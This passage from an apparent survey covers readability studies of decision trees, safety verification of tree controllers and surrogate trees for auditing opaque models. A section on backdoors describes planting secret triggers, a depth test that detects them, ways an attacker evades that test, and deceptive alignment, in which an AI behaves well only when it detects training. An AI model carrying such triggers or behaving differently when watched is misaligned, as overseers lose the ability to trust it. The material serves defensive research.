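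None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. That is weak evidence that size is harmless, because Lage and colleagues had screened out the people who struggled and told the rest to put accuracy before speed.

The type of question did affect accuracy. Lage's participants made more mistakes, and took roughly 9 to 21 seconds longer, when they had to say whether a changed fact would alter the verdict on a recommendation than when they had to predict the system's answer. Slack's participants found the two kinds of question equally easy on trees, perhaps because they only had to give the new answer, while Lage's had to compare the situations before and after the change.

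### Tables, trees and lists of rules

A full listing can be a diagram, a table or a list of sentences. All three describe the same behaviour, but readers may perform differently with each. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (2011), Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues measured how quickly, accurately and confidently people used the three formats. According to Piltaver and colleagues, participants classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and decided whether two models were equivalent.

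The results favoured tables in which each case fits exactly one row. Such a table is a full listing, so the results give some support for giving auditors a table of rules instead of a diagram. However, the participants were all business students who had never used any of the formats, and the models had only two possible answers.

Other studies reach different conclusions about the best format. Piltaver and colleagues describe a survey by Allahyari and Lavesson in which 50 students compared pairs of models and found trees more understandable than rules. Lage and colleagues mention a 1992 study of games in which users preferred trees to tables. Both studies recorded opinions, though, and people don't always perform best with the format they prefer.

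People without technical training may want less than a whole tree. In interviews for *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to end users, some participants called trees the most logical form of explanation. But several thought even a tree with two features and two layers was unnecessary on the first screen, and one said it was more like a program. Another wanted to see only their own position on the tree. The office could therefore highlight a claimant's path and leave the rest of the tree in the background.

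### Grasping the whole tree

Of the tasks that Piltaver and colleagues set, finding an unusual property comes closest to testing whether people understand a whole tree, because they usually have to scan most of it. For example, one tree sends most birds to one leaf and a few flightless ones to another, and the respondent has to name flightlessness as the rare property. Experts got 89% of these questions right but students only 64%, although no tree had more than 11 leaves and the students had taken at least one data-mining course. The survey had only eight such questions, so the percentages are rough.

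Readers did much better at checking a statement about a class, at 96%, probably because they knew from the statement where to look. An auditor with a specific requirement, such as "never flag a claim filed on time", will probably do better than one told to look for anything odd. A computer can check specific requirements exactly, so people are weakest at the part of the job that is hardest to automate, which is looking for anything odd.

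Memory also limits how well people read trees. In a study reported in *Interactive Summarization and Exploration of Top Aggregate Query Answers* (2018), people sorted database records using the rules from a tree of depth 7, which had ten leaves for the top-ranked records. They recognised those records well while they could see the rules, but much less well from memory. Someone reading a full listing can always look back at it, but they have to remember rule 3 while reading rule 40 to notice that the two treat similar people differently.

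### Noticing when a model is wrong

People often want a readable model so that they can catch its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether readability helps with this. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression, a model that predicts a price by adding up weighted features. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions. In the first three experiments, the researchers varied whether people could see the weights and whether the model used two features or eight.

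In the first experiment, people who could see the weights of the two-feature model were the best at predicting its output. But they did not follow its predictions more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model with hidden weights followed theirs. For typical apartments, everyone would have done better, on average, by accepting the model's predictions.

More surprisingly, when the model predicted far too high a price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, people who could see its weights corrected the mistake less than people who couldn't. The model had added $350,000 for each bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

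The researchers suspected that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the odd apartment. Two further experiments fit this explanation:

- When people estimated all the prices themselves before they saw the model, seeing its weights made no difference to how well they corrected the mistake.
- When a message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms, the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. Without the message, it was still there.

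Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues list trees among the models that might give different results. A tree's path may be less distracting because it has no weights to multiply. But the basic problem could still easily arise, because a person following a model's steps has less attention for the case itself. For example, a loan officer tracing a 97-year-old's path through Marton's credit tree may not stop to ask whether the bank has any experience with borrowers of that age. Printing the range of training ages next to the rule would serve the same purpose as the message in the experiment.

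The participants in the experiments judged one apartment after another. The researchers worked more like auditors, and the visible weights helped them. They saw that the model gave bathrooms a high value regardless of an apartment's other features, and used this to design apartments that the model would get wrong. They point out that this would have been harder with a model whose workings they could not see. So a readable model can help someone who has time to search it for weaknesses, even if it doesn't help someone who has to decide the next case.

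### Letting language models judge readability

Tests with human readers are slow and expensive, especially if the readers have to be specialists. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Jia, Chen and colleagues (2025) used language models instead of human readers. They studied video streaming, where a program repeatedly chooses the picture quality for the next stretch of video.

Jia and colleagues started with a tree that an earlier method had derived from a neural network, with 31 leaves, a maximum depth of 8 and 14 features. The tree was too cautious on fast connections, so they removed a test and made it choose the highest video quality in more cases. Its score then fell from 3.81 to 3.77 on a fast network and also dropped slightly on a slow one. They blame the tree's complexity. That may be right, but a developer could understand every rule and still misjudge the edit, because the rules don't describe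 how connections and video players will respond to a different choice.

To find a more understandable tree, Jia and colleagues generated many trees that performed about equally well. They asked two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which tree in each pair was easier to understand, and discarded a tree only if both models judged it harder. Different runs agreed 60% of the time. Newer language models may be more consistent, but agreement between models would not show that developers find the chosen trees easier to read.

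Language models could also summarise a long listing in ordinary language. The summary may be wrong, but an auditor can check its precise claims against the tree's rules.

### How large a readable tree can be

Designers often assume a limit of around seven items. *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (2023), for example, rejects deep trees partly because their explanations exceed a "5-9 threshold" for human understanding, citing a 2000 psychology paper by Feldman. According to *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019), the conference version of the study with the aliens, Feldman found that how well people learn a concept depends on its logical complexity. The figure of about seven comes from Miller's 1956 paper on working memory. Neither result sets a limit for a tree on a page, because the reader can follow a path without memorising anything.

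The other common approach is to measure difficulty by the number of leaves. In a study of 11 small trees by Piltaver and colleagues, the number of leaves had a correlation of 0.97 with how hard respondents thought the tree was to understand, compared with 0.57 for depth. But the best measure seems to vary. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage and colleagues used people's performance to choose between models, and the results tended to favour different measures of simplicity on different data sets.

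Leaf counts also don't measure how hard each test is to understand. *Literati* (2026) presents a method for building trees with curved tests like those of Upadhya and Cohen, and measures their readability by depth and leaf count. On one data set, such a tree with 20 leaves fits the training cases as well as an ordinary tree with 40. But each curve is a new concept for the reader, and new concepts slowed Lage's readers far more than extra lines did, so the smaller tree may not be easier to read.

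The experiments support using trees of about ten leaves with readers who have some training. These readers follow single cases almost perfectly and answer most questions about the whole tree correctly, but they still make a good many mistakes. Lists of up to ten rules also worked for members of the public who had passed a practice test. Difficulty rises gradually with size and depth, and no study found a size at which reading suddenly fails. Difficulty also depends on the reader, the question and the names of the features. Piltaver and colleagues warn against applying their results to much larger trees.

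The average CART tree in the comparison by Park and colleagues is within the range of sizes tested, but their more accurate trees were on average about twice the size of the largest tree that participants in Piltaver's survey had to read. Trees with 500 leaves, like those trained on handwritten digits, are so far outside the tested range that the experiments give no reason to expect anyone to understand one by reading its rules.

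## Checking trees against safety requirements and for hidden triggers

A program can find every dangerous rule in a tree, including those a person reading 500 rules might miss, provided someone can define exactly what counts as dangerous. Verification means proving that a model meets a stated requirement on every input in a stated set. For a tree whose decisions are independent of each other, this takes little more than the earlier check for forbidden outcomes. It is much harder when the tree controls a machine, because each decision then affects the next input.

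### Requirements on a single decision

As in the earlier check, a program looks for overlaps between the regions that give a particular answer and the forbidden set, which contains the inputs for which the requirement rules out that answer. With numerical features the regions are boxes, and two boxes overlap exactly when their intervals overlap on every feature. Suppose the bank with Marton's credit tree must never refuse an applicant who has no loan and a balance above 50,000. One refusal rule requires a loan and another requires a balance below 10,354.5, so neither overlaps the forbidden set. The rule that refuses people aged 26 or under with larger balances does overlap it. The overlap contains everyone with no loan, a balance from 50,001 to 99,999 and an age from 18 to 26, so the tree wrongly refuses 49,999 × 9 = 449,991 possible applicants.

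A requirement can also combine features. Suppose the bank may give credit only if the balance is at least 100 times the applicant's age. The tree's only credit rule requires an age of at least 27 and a balance above 10,354.5. The worst case in that box is the oldest applicant with the smallest balance, who is 97 and has 10,355. Since 100 × 97 = 9,700, this applicant meets the requirement, and so do all 6,364,795 possible applicants in the box. The same check works for any limit on a weighted sum, because the sum always reaches its extreme at a corner of the box.

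### When each decision changes the next input

A controller is a model that repeatedly receives the state of a system, such as the positions and speeds of its parts, and chooses an action. The action changes the state, and the new state is the controller's next input. A tree doesn't describe how actions change the state, so a safety proof also needs a model of the environment, which gives the next state for every state and action.

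Consider an invented thermostat with one test. It turns the heating on below 20 degrees and off otherwise, and the room must stay between 18 and 23 degrees. Suppose the room warms by 2 degrees a minute with the heating on and cools by 1 degree a minute with it off. If the temperature is now at least 19 and below 22, there are two cases:

- If it is below 20, the heating comes on, and a minute later the temperature is at least 21 and below 22.
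- If it is 20 or more, the heating stays off, and a minute later the temperature is at least 19 and below 21.

Either way, the temperature is still at least 19 and below 22, so it can never leave that range. Computer scientists call such a set of states an invariant. Checking a single step is enough to prove that a system that starts inside the set will always stay there. But if someone opens a window and the room cools by 3 degrees a minute, a room at 20 degrees drops to 17, and the thermostat breaks the requirement even though its two rules haven't changed.

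Often nobody knows a suitable invariant. A program can then follow the system step by step from a box that contains every possible starting state. It cuts the box along the tree's thresholds so that each piece gets one action, moves each piece according to the model of the environment, and repeats, though the number of pieces can grow at every step.

Another approach is to write all the steps as one large formula and give it to a solver. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) describes a compromise in which the solver handles a few steps at a time, and the program encloses the states the system can reach in a box before continuing. This is often more manageable, but the box also contains states the system can't reach, and these can build up over many steps and cause false alarms.

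### Training a tree to replace a network

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, using a score called the reward. It has worked well for neural networks, but trees are harder to train this way. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, therefore trained a network first and then trained a tree to imitate it. Their method, VIPER, repeats three steps:

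1. Run the system with the latest tree in control (or the network, the first time) and record the states it reaches.
2. Add these states to the training data, each labelled with the action the network would take there.
3. Use CART to grow a new tree from the data, giving more weight to states where a wrong action would cost the most reward.

VIPER then keeps the best of these trees. The first step is needed because a tree that makes a small mistake can end up in states the network would never have reached, and the training data has to cover those states. The weighting keeps the trees small. On the Atari game Pong, a VIPER tree with 769 nodes got a perfect score, while an earlier method without the weighting needed 7,967 nodes.

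The tree then replaces the network, so a proof about the tree is a proof about the controller in use. If the network stays in control, a proof about the tree may not hold for the network. Farooq and Iqbal (2026) kept the networks in control in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, so they could only test by simulation whether results proved for the trees also held for the networks.

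### Proving that a paddle never misses

Bastani and colleagues built a simplified Pong to try out verification. A ball bounces around a screen 30 units wide and 20 high, with walls at the top and sides and a movable paddle at the bottom. Five numbers describe the state: two for the ball's position, two for its velocity and one for the paddle's position. VIPER produced a tree with 31 nodes, 16 of them leaves. The tree got a perfect score in test games.

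The researchers wanted to prove that whenever the ball starts in the top half of the screen, it returns there within 40 steps. If this is true, the ball keeps returning and the paddle never misses. Forty steps are enough because the ball moves at least one unit up or down per step, and the trip down and back covers at most 40 units.

Within one leaf's region the paddle always does the same thing, and the ball travels in a straight line until it hits something. The state space therefore divides into pieces, in each of which the next state is a linear function of the current one. A single pass through the tree has only 16 possible outcomes, but 40 passes have up to 16^40, or about 10^48, which is too many to list. Instead, the researchers wrote a formula stating that the ball starts in the top half and does not return in time, and gave it to Z3, a solver for formulas that combine logic with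 linear inequalities. Any values that make the formula true describe a game the controller loses, so if there are none, it never loses.

Z3 found a losing game. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. The researchers examined this counterexample and found two repairs, each of which was enough by itself:

- They added a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in the part of the state space where the tree had gone wrong.
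- They lengthened the paddle from 8 units to 9.

Z3 then proved that the controller never loses with either repair. Every check took less than five seconds. The longer paddle fixed the problem without changing any rules, so someone who saw only the rules could not have known whether the controller was safe.

The neural network did not lose the game that Z3 found. But the researchers had no way of knowing whether it would lose others.

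They also had no model of the original Atari game's dynamics, so they couldn't prove that the 769-node tree always wins. They could only measure how much a state can change before the tree's action changes, which took under 2.9 seconds for each of five states. For a network trained on the same game, the verification program Reluplex took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. Reluplex dates from 2017, so the gap may be smaller with current tools.

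### Ten steps of balancing a pole

Cart-pole is a standard test problem in which a cart moves left and right to keep a hinged pole upright. The state consists of the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle and how fast the pole is turning. VIPER found a tree with one test and two leaves that kept the pole up in test runs of 200 steps. Bastani and colleagues then used Z3 to prove that the pole never leans too far if all four numbers start within 0.05 of zero. The proof took 1.5 seconds, but it has two important limits:

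- It covers only the first ten steps. In the standard simulation, that is a fifth of a second.
- It replaces the true equations of motion, which are not linear, with a linear approximation. The approximation is good while the pole is nearly upright, but strictly speaking the proof is about the approximation.

They also wanted to prove stability, meaning that the pole settles upright. Neither the network nor the tree was stable, because the reward only required the pole not to fall. The researchers therefore trained another tree to imitate a conventional controller designed for stability, with a linear formula at each leaf instead of a fixed action. They proved in 3.9 seconds that this tree brings the system to rest from any state within 0.03 of the balance point. The result holds for unlimited time, but it still relies on an approximation of the motion, though a more accurate one than before.

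The ten-step limit matters because proofs can fail over longer runs. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) built a verifier that follows boxes of states through a tree controller, and tested it on cart-pole. They trained 21 new trees with VIPER and 32 controllers with a newer method, then selected three of each that scored close to the maximum in tests of up to 500 steps. The verifier proved all six safe for ten steps but none for 200, and for one the proof stopped after 27 steps.

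A controller without a proof may still be safe, because the boxes can include states that the system never reaches and the verifier sometimes ran out of memory. For two of the VIPER trees, however, the researchers found actual starting states that led to a failure. One of these trees failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so a test of 1,000 runs would have about a one-in-8,000 chance of finding a failure.

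König and colleagues also used the failures to improve the trees. Their method traces each failing box back to states before the failure and trains the tree further from there. They tested it on a second problem, in which a car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. None of the original trees reached the goal within 200 steps from every starting position. In 53 of 60 runs, the method produced a tree that provably does. The same procedure with ordinary starting states succeeded in 46 runs, so the failures helped, but much of the improvement came from the extra training.

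On cart-pole, the average proof grew from 64 steps to at least 93, and the average score fell from 496 to 423 out of 500. The verifier ran out of memory before any proof reached 200 steps, even though cart-pole has only four features. The computation needed for verification grows with both the number of features and the size of the tree.

### Starting from a controller that is already correct

Engineers can also compute a correct controller first and then turn it into a tree. Existing programs divide the state space into small cells and work out which actions are safe in each. The result is a table that provably meets the requirement but may have millions of entries. *dtControl* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool that rewrites such a table as a tree. The tool keeps splitting until every leaf agrees exactly with the table, so the original proof still applies. The proof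 would not carry over to an ordinary CART tree, which only approximates its training data.

The table often allows several actions in a cell. A tree can keep them all, but keeping only one can make it much smaller. When choosing, dtControl favours the action that is safe in the most cells. The sizes given in the table are for trees whose tests each use one feature.

| System | States in the original table | Leaves if the tree keeps all safe actions | Leaves if it keeps one |
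|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 271 | 127 | 6 |
| Heating for ten rooms | 26,244 | 8,649 | 4 |
| Cruise control | 295,615 | 494 | 2 |
| Truck and trailer | 1,386,211 | 169,195 | 21,598 |
| Road traffic | 16,639,662 | 6,287 | 98 |
| Aircraft | 2,135,056 | 456,929 | The table has only one per state |

The heating tree tests the temperature in only two of the ten rooms, one for each of the two heaters, so the building needs two temperature sensors instead of ten. The aircraft tree reproduces its table just as accurately, but it has 456,929 rules, which is too many for anyone to read.

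A small tree can also be safe but perform badly. *dtControl 2.0* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2021) explains that the cruise-control tree with two leaves makes the car slow down until it reaches its minimum speed, so it never hits the car in front but doesn't keep up with it either. The paper also reports a tree with 11 nodes, built using tests based on the equations of motion, that keeps every safe action and allows the best possible performance. It warns that keeping only one action per state can break a requirement to reach a goal, because the tree might always choose a permitted action that leaves the system where it is.

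The researchers also found a bug in the model of the environment by reading a small cruise-control tree. They noticed that the car slowed down when the car in front was far away, which made no sense, and traced this to the model. A verifier using the same model would have accepted the behaviour as correct.

### Searching for the best small controller

If an environment has a simulator but no known equations, a program can search for a good tree directly. *In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2024) does this for trees up to a chosen size, with thresholds from a fixed grid. The program runs trees in the simulator from a set of starting states and keeps the one that performs best.

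The program saves time by skipping trees that would behave identically. Suppose a tree tests whether a feature is at least 1, and the smallest value that passed during a run was 2.3. Raising the threshold to 2 would produce the same run, so the program moves on to 3. On the car problem, with 100 starting states, this reduced the number of simulated trees from 518,000 to 24,000 and the time from 6.6 seconds to 0.4.

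The time still rises steeply with tree size. For cart-pole, it went from 0.1 seconds for trees with up to three tests to 40 seconds for trees with up to six. Using finer thresholds also takes longer. On the car problem, going from 5 to 20 thresholds per feature raised the time from 6 seconds to over 7 minutes.

The chosen tree is the best of its size for those thresholds and starting states. It may still fail from a starting state the program did not try, so proving the tree safe from every starting state would again require a model of the environment.

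In *Transparent AI by Design*, Demirović (2025) considers research on tree controllers to be at an early stage and warns that a small tree may not suit a system in which many features matter. Consistent with this warning, VIPER's tree for a simulated running robot scored nearly as well as the network (4,014 against 4,189) but had 9,757 nodes, and Bastani and colleagues report no safety proof for it.

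### Spotting a planted trigger by its depth

All these checks need someone to state the requirement in advance. That is difficult if an attacker has altered a model to give a wrong answer on one secret input, known as a trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied whether a defender can recognise the trigger when it arrives. The work comes from the Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical research on keeping AI systems safe. It describes the problem as a game:

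1. The attacker chooses a clean model.
2. Chance selects an input to be the trigger.
3. The attacker alters the model so that its answer changes on the trigger but on no more than a tiny share of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the clean model with a random input or the altered model with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender can inspect the model but never sees both versions. For a tree with yes/no features, the defender only needs to check the depth of the leaf that the input reaches.

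Ordinary inputs rarely reach deep leaves. If no path repeats a test, a leaf at depth k covers 1/2^k of all inputs. In a tree with s leaves, a random input reaches depth k or more with probability at most s/2^k. With 1,000 leaves and a depth of 20, this bound is 1,000/1,048,576, or about 0.1%.

But the trigger almost always reaches a deep leaf in the altered tree. Suppose it reaches a leaf at depth a in the clean tree and one at depth b in the altered tree. The trees disagree on every input that reaches both leaves. The two paths fix at most a + b features, so the trees disagree on at least 1/2^(a+b) of all inputs. If the attacker may change the output for at most one input in 2^40, about one in a trillion, then a + b must be at least 40. The trigger was chosen at random, so a is below 20 with a probability of about 99.9%, and b must then be at least 21.

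A defender who flags every input that reaches depth 20 or more therefore catches about 99.9% of triggers and wrongly flags about 0.1% of ordinary inputs. The check takes no longer than running the tree once.

For example, a corrupt employee at the benefits office might alter a large tree so that a friend's claim isn't flagged. The new path has to test many details of that claim to leave almost all other claims unaffected, so it ends in an unusually deep leaf. If the office still has the original tree, it can find every change by comparing the two trees rule by rule. The depth test is useful when the office has only the suspect tree. Even then, a deep leaf is only a warning sign, because CART can also grow one from data that nobody has tampered with.

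### Where the depth test fails

The guarantee assumes that all combinations of feature values are equally likely, which is rarely true of real cases. Suppose the office records a separate yes/no feature for every postcode and every date of birth. Two "yes" answers may then single out one person, so a trigger could sit at depth 2. An auditor could instead look for leaves that real cases rarely reach. Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar tests may work when some inputs are more likely than others, but have not proved it.

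The random choice of trigger also matters, because an attacker who can choose the trigger may pick an input that already reaches a deep leaf in the clean tree. For example, the benefits tree might have a long path that flags a rare kind of fraud. If the employee deletes the end of that path, the fraudulent claim reaches a shallower leaf that doesn't flag it, and the depth test doesn't detect the change.

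Christiano and colleagues proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that, for general circuits built from "and", "or" and "not", no polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than guessing. Even for simpler logical formulas, an obvious counterpart of the depth test fails, namely looking for an "and" or an "or" that receives an unusual combination of inputs. The paper gives a formula with a planted trigger in which every such combination occurs on at least one in eight random inputs.

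The researchers study triggers as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well when it detects signs that it is in training and badly when those signs are missing. They consider the analogy flawed because their attacker must use a randomly chosen trigger, while a deceptive system's bad behaviour would arise from its design and training data, without a comparable restriction. However, the system's developers would have a full record of its training, which the defender in the game lacks.

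They also doubt defences that train a new model for comparison, since similar training may have produced the deception. Tests that examine how a model reaches an answer, such as the depth test, seem more promising to them, but they know of few examples.

The paper leaves open whether an efficient defence exists for circuits with very few layers. It also conjectures that some class of quickly computable models is easy to defend but hard to learn from examples. Neither question appears to have a published answer as of early December 2026.

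## Using a tree to stand in for an opaque model

Most models that people want to audit aren't trees, and rewriting a network or an ensemble exactly as a tree usually produces too many leaves to read. A common compromise is to train a small tree, called a surrogate, to imitate the opaque model, and to read the surrogate instead. The surrogate's fidelity is the share of inputs, drawn from a stated distribution, on which it and the model give the same answer.

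### Training a tree on a model's answers

Suppose the benefits office buys a neural network to choose which claims to investigate. The supplier keeps the parameters secret, but an auditor can submit claims and see which ones the network flags. To build a stand-in, the auditor takes four steps:

1. Choose inputs, such as past claims or invented claims that resemble them.
2. Submit each one and record the network's answer.
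3. Train a tree on these inputs, using the network's answers in place of the real outcomes.
4. Submit fresh inputs and count how often the tree and the network agree.

The tree should reproduce all of the network's behaviour, including its mistakes. If the network wrongly flags a certain kind of claim, a good stand-in has a rule that flags those claims too. Step 4 needs fresh inputs because a tree with enough leaves can match every answer it was trained on and still often disagree with the network on other claims.

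Access to the model also removes a weakness of ordinary tree-building. Every split divides the training cases, so CART chooses the tests deep in a tree using very few cases. An auditor who can run the model can generate more inputs that satisfy the conditions on a path and get the model's output for each.

Craven and Shavlik's 1995 paper *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* describes TREPAN, a program that builds a decision tree to imitate a trained neural network. TREPAN uses at least 1,000 cases to choose each test. It always extends the tree at the leaf where fidelity to the network could improve most. It estimates that improvement by multiplying the share of inputs that reach the leaf by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree. A leaf with 40% of the inputs and 10% disagreement scores 0.04. A leaf with 1% of the inputs scores at most 0.01,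 even if the tree disagrees with the network on all of them, so leaves that few inputs reach tend to be extended last.

Craven and Shavlik limited the trees to 15 tests, some of which had the form "at least two of these three conditions". They measured the trees' fidelity and accuracy on test cases.

| Data | Fidelity of stand-in | Accuracy of network | Accuracy of stand-in | Accuracy of C4.5 tree trained on real outcomes |
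|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional votes | 95.9% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% |
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 92.4% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% |
| DNA promoters | 85.7% | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% |

TREPAN draws each feature's value separately, so it can invent unlikely combinations, such as a twenty-year-old with thirty years of contributions. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) fits bell-shaped clusters to the training data and draws new inputs from those, which preserves some of the ways features vary together. Its trees had higher fidelity than CART trees in all 12 additional comparisons, though the level varied. For a controller that drives a stuck car out of a valley, fidelity was 81.3%, against 78.6% for CART, so the better tree still chose a different action from the controller in almost one state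 in five.

They also proved that, as the number of queries grows, their tree approaches the one the greedy procedure would build with unlimited answers from the model. That tree can still differ from the model because it has a fixed number of leaves.

Sometimes an auditor can observe a model but can't choose its inputs. Bewley and Lawry (2021), in *TRIPLETREE*, built stand-in trees for controllers from recorded behaviour alone. They argue that a tree that only predicts the next action leaves many reasonable questions about performance unanswered. Each leaf of their trees therefore also holds estimates of future reward, the expected change in the system's state, and how often the system moves from that leaf to each of the others. No data supports these estimates in states the controller never visited during recording.

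### What 98% fidelity leaves open

A full listing of the stand-in tree's behaviour describes the tree exactly, but it proves nothing about how the original model would answer an input that nobody has tried.

Suppose the office's network behaves exactly like the benefits tree, flagging late claims with a changed address or an earlier overpayment. The auditor's simpler stand-in flags late claims only if the address has changed. Of a million claims, 80,000 are late, and these divide equally among the four combinations of address and overpayment. The network and the stand-in disagree only on the 20,000 late claims with an unchanged address and an earlier overpayment, so fidelity is 98%.

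Earlier overpayments are the only reason for 20,000 of the network's 60,000 flags, but an auditor who reads the stand-in tree's rules will conclude that they never matter.

The fidelity of this stand-in depends entirely on which claims the auditor uses to measure it:

| Claims used to measure fidelity | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| All million claims | 98% |
| All 1,024 possible inputs, equally weighted | 87.5% |
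| Late claims | 75% |
| Late claims with an earlier overpayment | 50% |
| Late claims with an earlier overpayment and the same address | 0% |

The auditor could measure fidelity separately for every group defined by the values of three features. With ten yes/no features there are 960 such groups, which is manageable. With a hundred there are about 1.3 million, and many would contain too few claims to measure. The auditor could also train a second tree to predict where the first one and the network disagree. In this example it would probably find the group quickly, but it could easily miss a group of twenty people.

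High fidelity is also easy to reach when one answer is rare. A tree with a single leaf that never flags a claim would agree with this network on 94% of claims. The kappa statistic corrects for this by measuring how far agreement exceeds the level expected by chance, given how often each model flags claims. For the stand-in with 98% fidelity, chance agreement is 90.5%, and kappa is (98 − 90.5)/(100 − 90.5), or about 0.79. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) requires at least 0.8, so the stand-in would narrowly fail. The paper also compares the strength of the answers and the overall accuracy, and checks whether changes inside the network have the effects the proposed rule predicts.

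A stand-in's fidelity limits how often the model can break a requirement that the stand-in meets. Suppose a tree agrees with a network on at least 98% of claims and never flags one filed on time. The network can then flag an on-time claim only where the two disagree, which is at most 2% of all claims. But an auditor could also test the network directly on a few thousand random on-time claims, so a stand-in adds little when someone has already written down what to check.

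A stand-in can also be selected to look fairer than the model it describes.

### Finding questions to put to the model

Stand-in trees are more useful for suggesting what to check. Bastani and colleagues built one for a random forest that predicts the risk of diabetes. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree predicted low risk for those with any of several other diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician said these conditions have no known connection with diabetes. The likely explanation was that people with such a diagnosis had seen a doctor, who may also have suggested ways to reduce their risk.

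The researchers then confirmed that the pattern was present in both the forest and the patient data. Because of this pattern, a hospital that trusted the forest might withdraw preventive care from people whose risk is low only because they receive it. A standard ranking of features by influence would not have revealed the pattern, since none of the diagnoses in that part of the tree was among the forest's top 40 features.

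Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested how reliable such leads are. They trained eight models to predict outcomes after a stroke and made 24 copies with one planted flaw each, such as underestimating the risk for a particular group. GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models three times, using only queries. For each, it wrote a long formula as a stand-in and listed suspected problems.

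The formulas captured 97.6% of the variation in the models' outputs on average, but they had a median of 128 terms. GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, while a script written to look for these kinds of flaw found all 24. However, a program could check 1,089 of the reported problems, and 60% of those failed. Most of the failures were real but very small features of the model, while about 15% of the 1,089 described something the program could not find in the model at all.

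The study also shows that a formula can match a model closely overall and still miss a serious flaw. For comparison, an analyst fitted a formula with 42 terms to each model. The formula captured at least 96.8% of the variation in each of the eight logistic regressions. But six of those regressions had planted flaws, including sudden jumps in risk that the formula's smooth curves could not reproduce.

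### Whether a small enough tree exists

An auditor whose stand-in has low fidelity may wonder whether a better one exists. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, studied this for models with yes/no answers. They fix the kinds of test that a tree may use, and require those to be simple in a technical sense that includes thresholds on a fixed list of features. They prove that exactly one of three things is then true of any model:

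- For some distributions of inputs, no tree built from these tests comes close to the model.
- Trees can match the model as closely as anyone likes, but no limit on their depth can be given in advance for a desired accuracy.
- One fixed depth is enough for any accuracy and any distribution.

Whether a tree can stand in for a model that answers "yes" inside a circle depends on the tree's tests and on where the inputs fall. If the tests can only compare left-right positions with thresholds, the tree can't reproduce the model, because it can't separate points directly above one another. If the tests can use straight lines at any angle, the tree can enclose the circle in a polygon, but the polygon needs more and more sides as the inputs get closer to the circle's edge. If no inputs fall in a thin ring just outside the circle, a single polygon whose edges stay within the ring gets every input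 right.

Surprisingly, nothing lies between the last two possibilities, such as a depth that must grow slowly as the permitted error shrinks. The proof starts from trees of some fixed depth that do slightly better than guessing, whatever the distribution. If such trees always exist, a majority vote among a fixed number of them can correct their individual errors. To turn the vote into one tree, Bressan and colleagues replace every leaf of the first tree with a copy of the second, every leaf of the result with a copy of the third, and so on. The final leaves hold the majority answer.

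A tree of fixed depth can still be too large to read, though. Combining 21 trees of depth 3 in this way can give a tree 63 tests deep, with up to 2^63 leaves. Parity also meets the definition, even though its tree for 20 features has over a million leaves. The theory shows only that a tree exists and doesn't provide a method for finding it.

*Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (Joshi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) presents ALPO, a program that searches for stand-in trees with at most five tests and scores each one on fidelity and simplicity. A fast search proposes candidates, then a SAT solver looks within a small margin of each candidate's scores for a tree that improves one score without lowering the other. If the solver finds one, that tree replaces the candidate. Otherwise, the solver has proved that no such tree exists within that margin.

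On a problem about a taxiing aircraft, the solver replaced a tree that had 91.6% fidelity with an equally simple one that had 91.8%. An earlier tool that searches for the best trade-offs overall produced nothing within 20 minutes on two of the four main problems. For each of those problems, ALPO returned at least four trees and proved two of the trees locally optimal.

The statistical guarantee is only that, with 90% confidence, the measured fidelity is within 25 percentage points of the true figure, so a measured 91.8% could mean a true fidelity of 67%. The margin is wide because it has to cover every tree the program might choose. An auditor could narrow it to about two points by testing the chosen tree on 1,000 fresh inputs. Under either guarantee, the auditor still doesn't know which inputs the tree and the model disagree on.

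### Describing language models with rules

Language models are harder to imitate with a tree because their inputs are text, which has no short list of features to test. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) simplified the problem by training 720 small language models to make yes/no decisions from ten labelled facts. Each model was trained to follow a hidden decision tree with a depth of one to four, so a good stand-in certainly existed. Another system was given ten of a model's decisions and had to predict the others, using GPT-5.1 to work out the rule.

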